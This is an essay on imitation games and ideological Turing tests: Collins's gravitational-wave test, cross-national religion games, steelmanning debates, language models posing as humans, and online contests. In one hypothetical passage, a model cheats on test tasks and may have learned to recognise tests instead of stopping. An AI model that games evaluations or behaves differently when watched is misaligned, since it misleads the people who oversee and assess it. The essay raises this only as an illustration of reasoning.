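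One transcript on the slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences shows why the judges had trouble. A judge asked two people about tennis and about Hawk-Eye, the camera system that decides whether a ball was in. One respondent said that Hawk-Eye "does not really alter viewing", but knew that the same technology in cricket was out by two to four millimetres, and argued that no line judge could tell a ball that touched the line from one that landed a millimetre away. The other was vaguer, saying for example that there is always some uncertainty with both people and technology. Four more judges then read the exchange. Two suspected the first respondent, and one of them explained that no sighted person would say Hawk-Eye doesn't alter the viewing. The other two suspected the second, who seemed oddly unfamiliar with Hawk-Eye for someone who claimed to watch Wimbledon.

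The judges were looking for ignorance, but the non-pretender's answers can look ignorant too. A sighted person who doesn't much care about tennis may say less about it than a blind person who follows the sport on the radio. Because the judges compare two answers side by side, a dull or careless non-pretender makes the pretender's job easier, and the score can't separate this effect from the pretender's skill.

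### A sociologist among physicists

In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recounts two attempts to pass as a gravitational-wave physicist. In the first, a physicist in the field set seven technical questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered by email through an intermediary. The questions could not be mathematical. Nine other physicists in the field then read both sets of answers, knowing that one of the respondents was Collins. Seven said they couldn't tell who was who, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

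Nobody identified Collins, so he passed. If the seven undecided judges count as "don't know", the identification ratio is (0 − 2) ÷ 9, or −0.22. Some retellings exaggerate the result. For example, Orzel (2006), in *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro*, says that seven of the nine experts chose Collins's answers as the real expert's, when those seven were actually undecided.

The questions required some thought. One was whether a laser interferometer could detect an imaginary gravitational wave that would make a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying circular. One respondent said yes, if the physicists added the changes in the detector's two arms instead of subtracting one from the other. The other said it would depend on the direction of the source, and described the plane from which a wave would leave no signal. A judge who saw merit in both answers would have had little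 reason to prefer either.

All nine judges read the same answers by the same two people, so their verdicts do not count as nine separate trials. None of them could ask a follow-up question, which might have allowed a practised interrogator to catch Collins out. Collins and Evans mention other conditions that helped him. Nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised the respondent's doctorate, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of personal style. These restrictions are reasonable for a test designed to isolate technical understanding, but they also make the test much easier than passing as a physicist over dinner at a conference.

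The ban on mathematics is more controversial. *Spot the physicist*, a review in Physics World, pointed out that a mathematical problem would expose a sociologist at once. Collins and Evans defend the ban by arguing that physicists don't do mathematics in meetings or when judging grant proposals either. The reviewer doubted their wider claim that many physicists hardly need mathematics, and asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said it was central to the work. The reviewer also thought a professional physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test.

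Collins's second test, in 2015, provides some evidence on this last point. A Cardiff physicist set eight new questions, and this time Collins was not the only outsider to answer them. The other respondents were three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. That made 72 answers, which the markers received in random order. They gave each answer between 1 point ("does not know GW physics") and 4 ("knows GW physics"), so the highest possible total was 32. The average totals were:

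| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

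The specialists gave Collins 25 points, close to the 27 they gave their colleagues and well above the 19 they gave the astronomers. This is better evidence than the first test because the questions clearly weren't easy enough for any clever outsider to answer. The most successful astronomer had scientific training and drew on seminars, popular articles and papers read for review committees, but had little immersion in the field. Collins's years of conversation were more useful for these questions. They might not be more useful for refereeing a technical paper, which can involve checking calculations and data, and the eight questions didn't test either skill.

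The scores depended on the judges as well as the answers. The social scientists without special knowledge gave every group between 17 and 20 points, barely distinguishing the experts from the outsiders. Collins later asked two physicists from a university where gravitational waves were not a major subject to mark the answers. One gave the specialists 25 points and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. The other's marks were close to random. Collins was puzzled that the first physicist had distinguished him from the specialists when the specialists themselves had not, and wondered whether the style of the answers had played a part.

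The second test also showed that some of Collins's knowledge was out of date. One question asked why a future detector should be built underground. Collins thought he was right and the physicists were wrong. He cited gravity gradients, small changes in the pull of gravity on a detector's mirrors, and attributed them mainly to wind changing the density of the air. That had been the accepted view a decade earlier, when he was more deeply involved in the field. By 2015 physicists had found that wind had little effect and were more concerned about tiny seismic ripples in the ground.

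Collins thinks that a few emails could fix errors like this, but that his lost familiarity with the people in the field would be harder to replace. When LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from the first two days of discussion. He knew only about 20 of the 45 senders, and he often couldn't tell how seriously to take a message because he didn't know who had written it or why. A few years earlier he would have known about 40 of them. Written answers to eight questions would not have revealed this loss, and a score of 25 points would have looked like a clear pass.

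### Religion in seven countries

Around 2007, between Collins's two tests, Evans used the game in a research methods course, with rounds on sexuality and religion. Slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences give identification ratios of 0.44 for sexuality and 0.68 for religion when the pretenders were straight or secular students, the majority groups at a British university. Both ratios were 0.00 when gay students and active Christians pretended. This fits the idea that minorities can't avoid hearing how the majority talks. Games between men and women gave a much smaller difference, 0.16 against 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. In games that began in the late 1980s, Collins had tried and failed to show that women were better than men at spotting men who posed as women. Looking back, Collins and Evans think men and women are probably quite good at posing as each other, which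 would make any difference small and hard to measure.

A European grant of about €2.26 million then let the group try the game on whole countries. According to Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016), an early aim of the project was to find out how many players it takes before the identification ratio stops changing much from one visit to the next. The researchers also made it a rule to count a result as sound only if they could repeat it at least once, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*.

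The religion games were based on the idea that even people without a faith learn to talk like believers where religion is widespread. In surveys, 85% of Poles and 75% of Italians said religion was important in their lives, compared with 45% or less in Finland, Hungary, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Evans and colleagues therefore predicted that non-religious students would pass as active Christians more easily in Poland and Italy than in the other five countries, and that results would be similar within each group.

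The researchers split the game into stages to get large enough numbers. First, students played ordinary games, each judging in one, pretending in another and answering honestly in a third. These games supplied the questions and the honest answers. On each visit, between 165 and 241 new pretenders then each answered one set of questions online. The researchers paired the pretenders' answers with the honest ones from the first stage and sent the transcripts to new judges, all active Christians. Two judges read each transcript, and the pass rate for a visit was the average of the two sets of judgements.

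| City | First visit | Second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Palermo | 99% | – |
| Wroclaw | 93% | – |
| Budapest | 84% | 59% |
| Cardiff | 74% | 61% |
| Helsinki | 65% | 64% |
| Trondheim | 57% | 38% |
| Rotterdam | 24% | 17% |

Italy and Poland ranked highest, as predicted, but pass rates in the "secular" countries ranged from 17% to 84%. The first Budapest result was closer to Wroclaw's than to the second Budapest result.

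To find out what had gone wrong in Budapest, Evans and colleagues gave the same transcripts to new judges in Pécs, another Hungarian city. The pass rate was similar, so the Budapest judges were probably not the cause. When the second visit gave a lower figure, the researchers decided that the first result had been an outlier, most likely because of how they had recruited the players and because the method was still new. They couldn't return to Trondheim for a third visit, and gave more weight to the first result there because it matched their expectations.

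Rotterdam's low figure did repeat, and the researchers treated it as a discovery. The city lies near the Dutch "Bible Belt", where many orthodox Protestants have their own schools, newspaper and political party, and the researchers think that many of the Christian students came from this community. Secular students would then have had little chance to hear how its members talk. The explanation is plausible and fits the theory, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the numbers and haven't tested it separately. If any figure that disagrees with the surveys can be treated as either an outlier or a discovery, the agreement of the rest is less impressive than it looks. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as a successful replication took judgement as well as statistics.

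Nobody repeated the two results that best support the prediction, those from Palermo and Wroclaw. Evans and colleagues didn't go back to either city because the pass rates there were already near the maximum and they needed the visits for other subjects. By the project's own rule, those results remain unconfirmed. Palermo's result is especially fragile because all 189 pretenders there answered one of only six sets of questions, whereas most other visits used at least 16. A few easy questions, or a few honest players who gave poor answers, could have raised the city's pass rate.

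The project found that in South Africa, white players understood black people better than black players understood white people. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the literature on the United States describes black people as knowing white people better than white people know them. Collins suggests that changing power relations may explain the result. According to CORDIS, the data were also noisy, and the questions and answers were much more interesting than the researchers had expected.

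### Crossing the street in Wichita

The most direct challenge to the results with blind people comes from Arsal and colleagues in Wichita, Kansas, who redesigned the game for cognitive psychology and contradicted one of Collins and Evans's main findings.

Arsal and colleagues changed the design for several reasons. In the classic game, some judges ask harder questions than others, which affects how well the pretenders do. Players can also pick up hints in one role and use them in another, and the Cardiff analysis had treated several judgements by the same person as if they came from different people. Arsal and colleagues instead gave eight blind and eight sighted people the same task, which was to imagine crossing a street at a busy junction and describe their thoughts aloud. Each participant did this twice, once honestly and once while pretending to belong to the other group, which produced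 32 descriptions.

A separate set of 221 judges then read or listened to the descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. Forty-six were blind, 136 were sighted people who rarely met blind people, and 39 were sighted orientation-and-mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get around. Every judge assessed all 32 descriptions, so the researchers could compare how well the three groups judged the same material.

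They scored the judges with d′, which measures how well someone can tell two things apart, regardless of any general tendency to say yes or no. A score of 0 is no better than guessing. The blind judges scored 0.94 when they tried to catch sighted people posing as blind. A judge with that score and no such tendency would be right about 68% of the time. On the same descriptions, the mobility specialists scored 0.68 and the other sighted judges 0.44. So far this agrees with Collins and Evans, in that sighted people were poor at passing as blind and blind judges were the best at catching them.

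But sighted judges could also catch blind people posing as sighted. They scored 0.67 and the mobility specialists scored 0.40, although the earlier experiments had suggested that both scores should be close to 0. Only the blind judges, who scored 0.24, failed to identify the pretenders reliably better than chance.

Arsal and colleagues suggest that Dreyfus may have been right about the importance of the body. A sighted person can get some idea of blindness by closing their eyes, but someone blind from birth has no equivalent way to find out what seeing is like. Another possibility is that sighted people don't talk much about how they cross the street. A blind person could then spend a lifetime among them without hearing which details they notice, and the theory would not predict that the blind person could reproduce those details. But this defense of the theory needs independent evidence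 that sighted people rarely discuss the subject.

The Wichita experiment used only eight pretenders in each direction and one task. The judges couldn't ask questions, so it tested less of the back-and-forth that Collins and Evans think people learn through conversation. The honest blind participants averaged 338 words, compared with 184 for the sighted people imitating them, so judges could have used length as a clue. Length can't explain the surprising result, though, because the blind pretenders' descriptions were about as short as the honest sighted ones.

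The mobility specialists had an average of 13 years' experience, but their advantage over ordinary sighted judges was small enough to be due to chance. Regular professional contact may teach people less about a group's experience and outlook than they expect, perhaps because a teacher and a pupil don't talk as two members of the group would. But Arsal and colleagues tested the specialists only as judges. Asking them to pose as blind would have tested more directly whether they had learned the group's language.

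### How the pretenders learned

None of these games can establish that a successful pretender learned from talk alone, as the strong interactional hypothesis requires, because the pass rate doesn't distinguish between ways of learning. The students in Palermo, for example, didn't consider themselves active Christians, but some may have gone to Mass as children and been confirmed before they lost interest. Those students would have passed partly because they had once done what believers do. Others may have learned about Catholicism from grandparents or at school, and a few may have looked things up, since they answered online.

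Collins is a more convincing example because his history is well documented and he never did a gravitational-wave physicist's work, but he is one person. The group results cover more people, but Collins and Evans point out that an average pass rate doesn't show what any particular member understands. Evans and colleagues suggest also collecting background information about the players. In the religion games, asking the pretenders whether they had ever belonged to a church would have separated those who once practised the faith from those who had only heard people talk about it.

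## What passing an ideological Turing test can and cannot prove

In an ideological Turing test, what the pretender understands matters more than how they learned it. According to LessWrong, passing is a sign of understanding the opposing ideology "on a deep level", but someone with much shallower knowledge can also pass.

Suppose an engineer who trusts iterative testing tries to pass as someone who expects superintelligence to be lethal by default. The engineer knows the camp's slogans, such as that humanity gets only one try, but needs to know more to explain the reasoning behind them. The camp argues that developers can correct a weak system that misbehaves, but a system powerful enough to stop them would leave no second attempt, and good behaviour in the weak system is poor evidence about the powerful one. A judge then asks about a new case, in which a company reports that its latest model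 cheats on 1% of test tasks, down from 8% for the previous model. To predict the camp's answer, the engineer has to work out that its members would ask whether the model has stopped cheating or has learned to recognise tests. Eventually, the engineer might come to see the report as they do and find the drop suspicious at first glance.

Passing an ideological Turing test might show that someone knows the opponents' slogans, knows their reasons, can predict their answers to new questions, or sees the matter as they do. People don't always acquire these kinds of understanding in that order. A long-standing member of the camp may find a detail in an answer suspicious without being able to say why.

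A prepared essay tests little beyond whether the writer knows a camp's slogans and reasons, while live questioning can also test whether they can predict the camp's answers. But a typed answer looks the same whether the writer worked it out or saw it at once, so the test can't directly show that anyone shares the camp's way of seeing. A reader of Caplan's follow-up post on Econlib (2011) thought this was right, because the test was about understanding, not about performing belief or feeling convincingly. However, the complaint that a rival lacks an intuition is mostly about this way of seeing, so a sceptic who passes can still face it. The complaint becomes harder to sustain if the missing intuition makes no difference to the sceptic's answers across many questions.

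### Memorised answers

The economist Noah Smith argued in *Against Ideological Turing Test* (2014) that someone could pass the test without understanding the ideology. He had in mind the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Smith thinks an ideology has a limited set of questions and answers, which an impostor could memorize. His example is Austrian economics, which builds on the axiom that humans act. If asked why anyone must accept the axiom, he would give a passage from the Mises Institute's website, according to which denying it is itself an action. Smith says the passage makes no sense to him, but he thinks that with some rewording he would have a decent chance of beating a sincere believer who had studied the website less carefully.

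This trick might get someone through a test of slogans and reasons, but it would fail against enough unfamiliar questions. One of Smith's readers compared it to memorising theorems for a mathematics exam, which helps only until the professor changes a problem enough to require insight. Judges in a test about AI could easily find unfamiliar questions, because new systems and results keep appearing and an impostor can't memorise a camp's reaction to them in advance.

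Smith's other example is the physicist Alan Sokal, who got a nonsensical article into the cultural studies journal *Social Text*. But as two readers pointed out, the editors said they were interested in it because a physicist wrote it. If so, they took Sokal for a friendly outsider, so he never passed as one of them.

Smith also asks what to make of someone who passes and then claims not to have understood the view. If passing defines understanding, as it nearly does in Collins's imitation games, that person must be wrong. But a pass can also be just evidence of understanding, and that evidence is stronger the less the contestant could have prepared for the questions.

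### Steelmanning or passing

Steelmanning, which many people consider a virtue in argument, means building the strongest version of a position, whether or not its holders would recognise it. Rob Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, calls it a skill that is occasionally useful. ("ITT" stands for ideological Turing test.) What another person believes is a question of fact, and someone who answers it with a more sensible belief has changed the subject, perhaps without either of them noticing. Bensinger likes "charity" even less, because the word can mean either being friendly to people or describing them accurately. It also makes criticism easy to dismiss, since anyone who makes a view sound absurd can be accused of being uncharitable.

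Bensinger would rather people learn about the subject itself, pass each other's ideological Turing tests, and look for cruxes, which are beliefs a person couldn't give up without changing their conclusion. To pass in his sense, someone must describe the other side's beliefs and reasoning correctly but need not imitate its jargon. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who complained that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

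In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Zack M. Davis (2024) argues that Bensinger has this backwards. Davis is usually more interested in the world than in other people's beliefs about it. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think learning to do so is worth his time because he already has strong reasons to doubt that it exists. He also doesn't want his critics to have to pass as him, because then he would hear about fewer of his mistakes. But he thinks anyone who wants the truth will routinely repair arguments. If a corrected version of a faulty criticism exposes a real weakness, he wants to know. Programmers do the same when they accept a colleague's suggestion with their own changes, and it is so common that they have no special name for it.

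Davis concedes that he would ask for a restatement from someone who kept attacking a distorted version of his view, and that people who think they are improving an argument sometimes make it worse. In the comments on his post, a reader asked how anyone could steelman an idea without first understanding it. Davis answered that understanding comes in degrees, and that he can often follow a comment well enough to learn from it even though he couldn't have written it.

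Another comment there describes how this can go wrong. Suppose a position rests on five arguments. Its holder omits one because it seems too obvious and two more because they are too subtle or the post is already too long, then states the remaining two imperfectly. A reader who improves those two may end up with a weaker case than the original five arguments and have no way to tell. For example, when the engineer hears that humanity gets only one try, the natural way to improve the argument is to call for more thorough testing before release. That proposal is sensible, but it omits the premise that tests on a weak system reveal little about a powerful one, which the camp may have thought too obvious to repeat. When the camp's members reject the improved version, the engineer may think they are being stubborn.

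Passing an ideological Turing test doesn't prove that someone can steelman the view. A commenter on Bensinger's post said that in an ongoing discussion they could pass the other person's test fairly well but couldn't steelman the view, and thought this held back their understanding. The same commenter had once spent more than an hour defending compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if everything is determined, against a religious opponent. The opponent finally said that the commenter had to be right in some sense, because people have free will and yet God knows the future perfectly. The opponent had mainly been objecting to misleading wording. Translating the view into religious terms revealed their agreement, which they might never have found by accurately repeating each other's statements.

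Davis is right about most arguments over AI systems themselves. The engineer can use a MIRI researcher's good objection to design a better experiment without learning to think like one. But the claim that a rival lacks an intuition is about a person. Steelmanning can't test it, because the engineer might build an excellent argument that nobody at MIRI believes. Davis's point about limited time is also weaker here. It works for extrasensory perception because he is already confident there is nothing in it, but a researcher who ignores a rival camp for the same reason assumes the answer to the question in dispute.

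Some people doubt that anyone talks with these distinctions in mind. A commenter on *In favor of steelmanning* who teaches undergraduates to be charitable said they had basically never chosen between steelmanning and trying to pass an ideological Turing test during a conversation. They thought of both as actions and of charity as a virtue, just as telling the truth is an action and honesty is a virtue.

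### The Complete and Honest test

A harder test seems an obvious way to get past slogans. *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* proposes a version with four extra conditions. The contestant must fool observers without rhetorical tricks, such as leaving out relevant information, and without making the other side look irrational. They must do this throughout very long debates with experts who question them closely. They must also be able to answer any evidence or argument they would use for their true position.

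The post claims that nobody can pass this test while holding a knockdown argument against the other side. If the engineer had one, an examiner could raise it, and the engineer would have to answer as a believer, honestly and without looking irrational. If the engineer can do that, the argument wasn't a knockdown one. Otherwise, the engineer fails the test. The two sides might instead disagree because they have different priors, the probabilities they start with before looking at the evidence. But the examiner could also raise any knockdown argument for preferring the engineer's priors. Anyone who passes must therefore accept that the other side is rational from some point of view, even if they don't share it.

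The reasoning holds, but one reader replied that someone who understands the other side perfectly can still fail this test if they know something the believers don't. Suppose the engineer has seen an unpublished experiment that would change the minds of most people in the rival camp. The engineer can explain exactly what they think and why, and predict what they will say tomorrow, but can't defend their view against that experiment. A colleague with the same understanding who has never heard of the experiment might pass. In other cases the believers have no good answer to an objection even after hearing it, so an accurate impersonator wouldn't have one either.

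On this test, learning a decisive fact lowers a person's score even though they understand the other side as well as before. The score therefore starts to measure agreement, or at least the lack of a decisive reason to disagree. Real believers would also fail if an examiner confronted them with the same fact. In Caplan's version, the pretender only has to do as well as real believers, so the believers' ignorance of the fact doesn't count against the pretender.

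Requiring long questioning by experts is still useful because it makes memorised answers less likely to work. The problem is requiring the contestant to defend the view against everything they know. Even that has some value as a private exercise, because someone who thinks they have a decisive argument could find out how the other side's best-informed people answer it.

In his original Econlib post, Caplan also suggested that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be correct if explaining it leads almost automatically to accepting it. He gave free trade as an example and admitted that the criterion was imperfect. If each of two AI camps could explain the other's position and still reject it, the criterion would count against both positions.

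### Who counts as a believer

Smith points out that the person taking the test can't decide who really holds the view, so someone else must. One of his readers saw a regress, because the organisers would first have to give the supposed believers their own ideological Turing test. Organisers can stop the regress by accepting what people say about themselves. This works reasonably well for religions and political parties but less well for alignment camps, since few people would call themselves "technological determinists".

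It is also unclear what to do if most believers argue badly. UnHerd notes that if Caplan hadn't limited his contest to people with doctorates, he could easily have found some who don't understand their own side's arguments. Among such people, a pretender can pass by arguing badly, while someone who has learned the best arguments may stand out. But organisers who exclude every bad arguer risk the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, which means protecting a claim about a group by declaring that members who contradict it don't belong.

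If most people who expect AI to kill everyone got the idea from headlines, an engineer could blend in among them by repeating the headlines, but would stand out by explaining why tests on weak systems may mislead. A contest against the general public could still show whether the engineer understands popular fears. To find out whether the engineer has missed an intuition that MIRI's researchers rely on, the organisers would have to recruit those researchers, or people the researchers accept as able to speak for them. The organisers would also have to choose these people before seeing any answers, so that nobody could disqualify a judge for being fooled.

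Some views are easier to fake than others. Another of Smith's readers observed that a UFO enthusiast could pass as a sceptic by saying that there has never been any good evidence, while a sceptic would need to learn the arbitrary explanations that enthusiasts consistently repeat. If MIRI's researchers passed as believers in iterative engineering more often than those believers passed as MIRI researchers, the reason might be that "build it, test it and fix it" is easier to imitate. Caplan's plan to compare his own success with Krugman's has the same weakness.

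### Language models as test-takers

Smith's impostor, who had memorised the answers, was hypothetical in 2014. Language models, trained on enormous amounts of text, now come closer to it than any person could. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a Collins-style imitation game in Finnish, with ChatGPT 5.2 pretending to be a Finn. They expected the model to fail because Finnish text is comparatively scarce and everyday speech differs markedly from the written language. Each of 36 judges put at least three questions to the model and to a human participant. In their final verdicts, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided, for an identification ratio of 0.03. The sample was small, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.35, so the judges may have had a modest ability to spot the model.

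The judges' mistakes show how much a pass depends on what judges expect. They cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 assessments of single answers, of which only 2 were right and 15 were wrong. In earlier games between people, language had been the best clue, because human pretenders stumbled over local ways of speaking. The model didn't. The researchers had asked it to write a suitable prompt for itself, and that prompt told it to use incomplete sentences and small hesitations. The judges might have done better with more accurate beliefs about what a model can do. A harder subject may also help judges detect a model. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model had the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

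Models can also imitate groups that disagree about theory. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) used a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had rated 30 statements from 0 to 100. The statements concerned scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it is, including things nobody can see, such as electrons. A model then answered as each of the 535 people. The prompt for each physicist gave only the person's field, type of research and years of experience, while the prompt for each philosopher gave the person's position in the debate. The average ratings of the people and the model differed by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers.

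Those gaps are small, but a model that gave every physicist the typical physicist's opinion would also produce small gaps, even if it matched particular people poorly. The machines' answers varied less than the humans' and contradicted each other less often. They also clustered around a middle value, while the humans' answers often spread out or crowded towards one end of the scale. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge that this was not a genuine Turing test, since it had no conversation and no judge. They still think a judge would probably fail to tell the two populations apart, which seems doubtful if the judge could see the spread of the answers as well as the averages. A person can make the same mistake by learning a camp's average opinion and presenting a member more consistent than any real one.

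In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) denies that learning from the internet is socialisation. A child first learns to speak, and to tell truth from falsehood, in a small group of people who describe the world consistently, whereas a model starts with written text from every group at once. Collins repeats that in some senses "language contains practice", and regards models that learn from human language as much closer to human socialisation than earlier AI, but this does not commit him to saying that a fluent model understands.

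Collins now leaves open whether language models really understand. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) call them "at worst, astonishingly convincing zombies", meaning that they may seem to understand without any human-like understanding. They add that models may actually have such understanding, but they prefer to study where models stop seeming to understand, which they expect to happen at the frontier of a science. When Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked their methods, the physicists recognised it as fringe work and declined to pursue it. Models have no access to the closed conversations in which physicists learn to make that judgement. Collins and Thorne can imagine placing a model among the physicists to learn as Collins did, though like him it would lack a general apprenticeship in physics.

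*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) supports the idea that access to experts' conversations matters. It reports that models working from these conversations put the experts' tacit knowledge into words more usefully than the experts did, and that novices learned more from the models' version. This fits Collins's belief that talk carries knowledge the speakers haven't stated. It also means that judges might reject an accurate account of their own reasons because they had never heard them put that way.

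Collins and Thorne are less convincing when they attribute models' progress to changes in what people have written and to manual corrections rather than to better reasoning. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model that imitates and refines the steps of successful reasoners is reasoning, since it can solve problems and produce new information even without fully understanding the concepts. This view fits better with models that solve problems that had no published solution. It also suggests that a model could predict a camp's answer to a new question by working from the camp's reasons, as the engineer would have to.

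Conversation alone may not reveal whether a model applies a camp's reasoning or has stored the camp's answers. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, in the form of rules that nobody has written into the system but that causally affect its behaviour. On that definition, researchers could tell the two cases apart by looking inside the model for such a rule. Finding one would still not show that the model sees the matter as the camp does.

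A pass is better evidence of understanding in a person than in a model, even if their answers are identical. Nobody can memorise everything a camp has published, so a person who answers a long series of new questions correctly has probably grasped the reasons that connect them, whereas a model may have seen similar versions of every question in training. But a person's pass is no longer better evidence if they let a model write the answers. This is easy to do online, so Caplan's chat room test would now need someone to supervise the contestants.

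## Ideological Turing tests on religion, diet and politics

Krugman never took up Caplan's challenge, but other people have since run ideological Turing tests on subjects from religion to Brexit. Bloggers organised the early contests for fun, and academics followed with larger samples and paid participants. Impostors have usually done well. How much that proves depends on how hard the tests were, and the judges could not question contestants directly in any of them.

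### Christians and atheists

Leah Libresco, then an atheist who blogged about religion and philosophy, ran the first of several contests in 2011. Christians and atheists each answered one set of questions as a Christian and another as an atheist, so every contestant answered honestly in one round and pretended in the other. Readers then rated how likely each writer was to be genuine.

According to Patheos' *Christian Round Winners*, 93 Christians judged the 15 entries in the Christian round. Libresco convinced 78% of them that she was a Christian, while the most successful real Christian convinced 76%. The least successful real Christian convinced only 30%, barely more than the two least successful atheists. On average, the eight Christians convinced 59% of the judges and six atheists convinced 49%, excluding one contestant whom the results list as both Christian and atheist. With so few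 writers, the ten-point gap could easily be luck.

The 85 atheists who judged the same entries, however, found the disguised atheists slightly more convincing than the real Christians, by 55% to 53%. Libresco noticed that the writers these judges picked as Christians were either atheists or fairly liberal Christians, such as one who thought other denominations might offer different paths to the truth. This somewhat supports Caplan's rule that only people who hold a view should judge whether others hold it.

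Real Christians did better the next year. In Patheos' *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2012]* (2012), the top three convinced between 85% and 88% of the Christian judges. Two atheists passed, with 68% and 60%, and the next one convinced 38%. Two real Christians did worse than that, with 35% and 21%, and Libresco wondered whether this was because her Christian readers tended to be conservative.

Patheos' *Atheist Round Winners [Turing 2013]* (2013) reports that two Catholic bloggers, Gilbert and Brendan Hodge, persuaded 74% and 70% of atheist judges that they were probably atheists. All five real atheists in the round ranked below them. Gilbert had some practice, since he had also played the year before.

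Some of these successes had little to do with understanding atheism. Libresco suspected that Gilbert had won votes by mentioning "System 1" and "System 2", psychologists' terms for fast and slow thinking. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, she recalled that a Catholic had won an earlier atheist round because many of the judges thought no Christian could enjoy the webcomic SMBC. She admitted that her first questions for atheists had been boring and easy to guess. Caplan, who voted in the 2011 contest, wrote on Econlib (2011) that he had taken references to obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist, and long discussions of why God permits evil as a sign of a fake. He was at most 80% sure of any answer.

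The players and judges were all volunteers. Patheos' *[Turing 2012] Pencils Down, Masks Off* (2012) introduces one contestant as an ordained pastor with an engineering degree, and Caplan had suspected the year before that Libresco was relying on "ultra-sophisticated Ivy League Christians". People who enjoy explaining what the other side believes are probably better at it than most. The judges mainly came from blogs that linked to the contest. In 2012 each entry had its own survey, and according to Patheos' *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012), the number of judges fell steeply as readers got tired. Libresco hoped to try chat logs instead of essays in a later year.

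Even the honest entries were sometimes a poor standard of comparison. One Catholic contestant wrote on Patheos that it had been really hard to answer questions about such important subjects without their usual examples and language. In a similar contest about social justice, run by the blogger Ozy, one supporter convinced 75% of readers that they were an opponent, finishing second to an impostor who convinced 85%. Amptoons' *Intellectual Turing Test Results* reports that the same supporter's honest entry tied for most suspicious among the entries by real supporters, perhaps because they had written it in a hurry.

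### Vegetarians and omnivores

In 2015 a LessWrong member organised a test about diet, described in *Vegetarian/Omnivore Ideological Turing Test Judging Round!* The writers came from the forum and its local group in Columbus, Ohio. One coin flip decided whether an entry would come from a vegetarian or an omnivore, and another whether the writer would be honest or pretend. The judges gave a probability that each entry was genuine, rather than voting.

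Fifty-three people judged the 13 entries, 43 from the forum and 10 from the local group. They were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. On average, they gave the impostors a 59% chance of being genuine and the honest writers 55%. Vegetarian judges did no better than omnivores, even on entries about being vegetarian. All 53 judges were also overconfident, in that each gave at least one probability below 40% or above 60%, although hardly anyone had evidence to justify it.

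The organiser's explanation was that diet, unlike religion or party politics, doesn't come with much shared culture. Vegetarians and omnivores on LessWrong may disagree about one or two things but otherwise read the same posts and argue the same way, so in Collins's terms they already speak the same language. One judge found that knowing ordinary vegetarians and omnivores didn't help, because the forum's omnivores said things like how much they looked forward to meat grown in test tubes. In 2018, Joshua Fox posted a report on LessWrong about another playtest of the ideological Turing test.

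### One-line reasons

The largest academic test required much less writing. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 writers online, 100 from each of six groups: vegans and non-vegans, supporters and opponents of Covid vaccines, and people who had voted for and against Brexit. Each writer imagined chatting with someone who shared their position and gave three reasons that person might offer. They then did the same for someone on the other side. This produced 1,200 arguments on each topic.

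Another 1,200 people, 200 from each group, rated their agreement with the arguments from 1 to 7. Ten people from each side rated each argument without knowing which side its writer was on.

Brand and colleagues used two criteria to decide whether an impostor's argument passed. Under the relative criterion, people who really held the view had to agree with the argument at least as much as they agreed with a typical argument from their own side. This threshold was the average rating that each group gave its own members' arguments, rounded to the nearest whole number. Under the absolute criterion, the rater had to choose "agree" or "strongly agree", the top two points on the scale.

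| Position argued | Average rating, real holders' arguments | Average rating, impostors' arguments | Impostors' pass rate, relative | Impostors' pass rate, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% | 32% |
| For Covid vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Against Covid vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% | 49% |
| For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% | 44% |
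| Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% | 46% |

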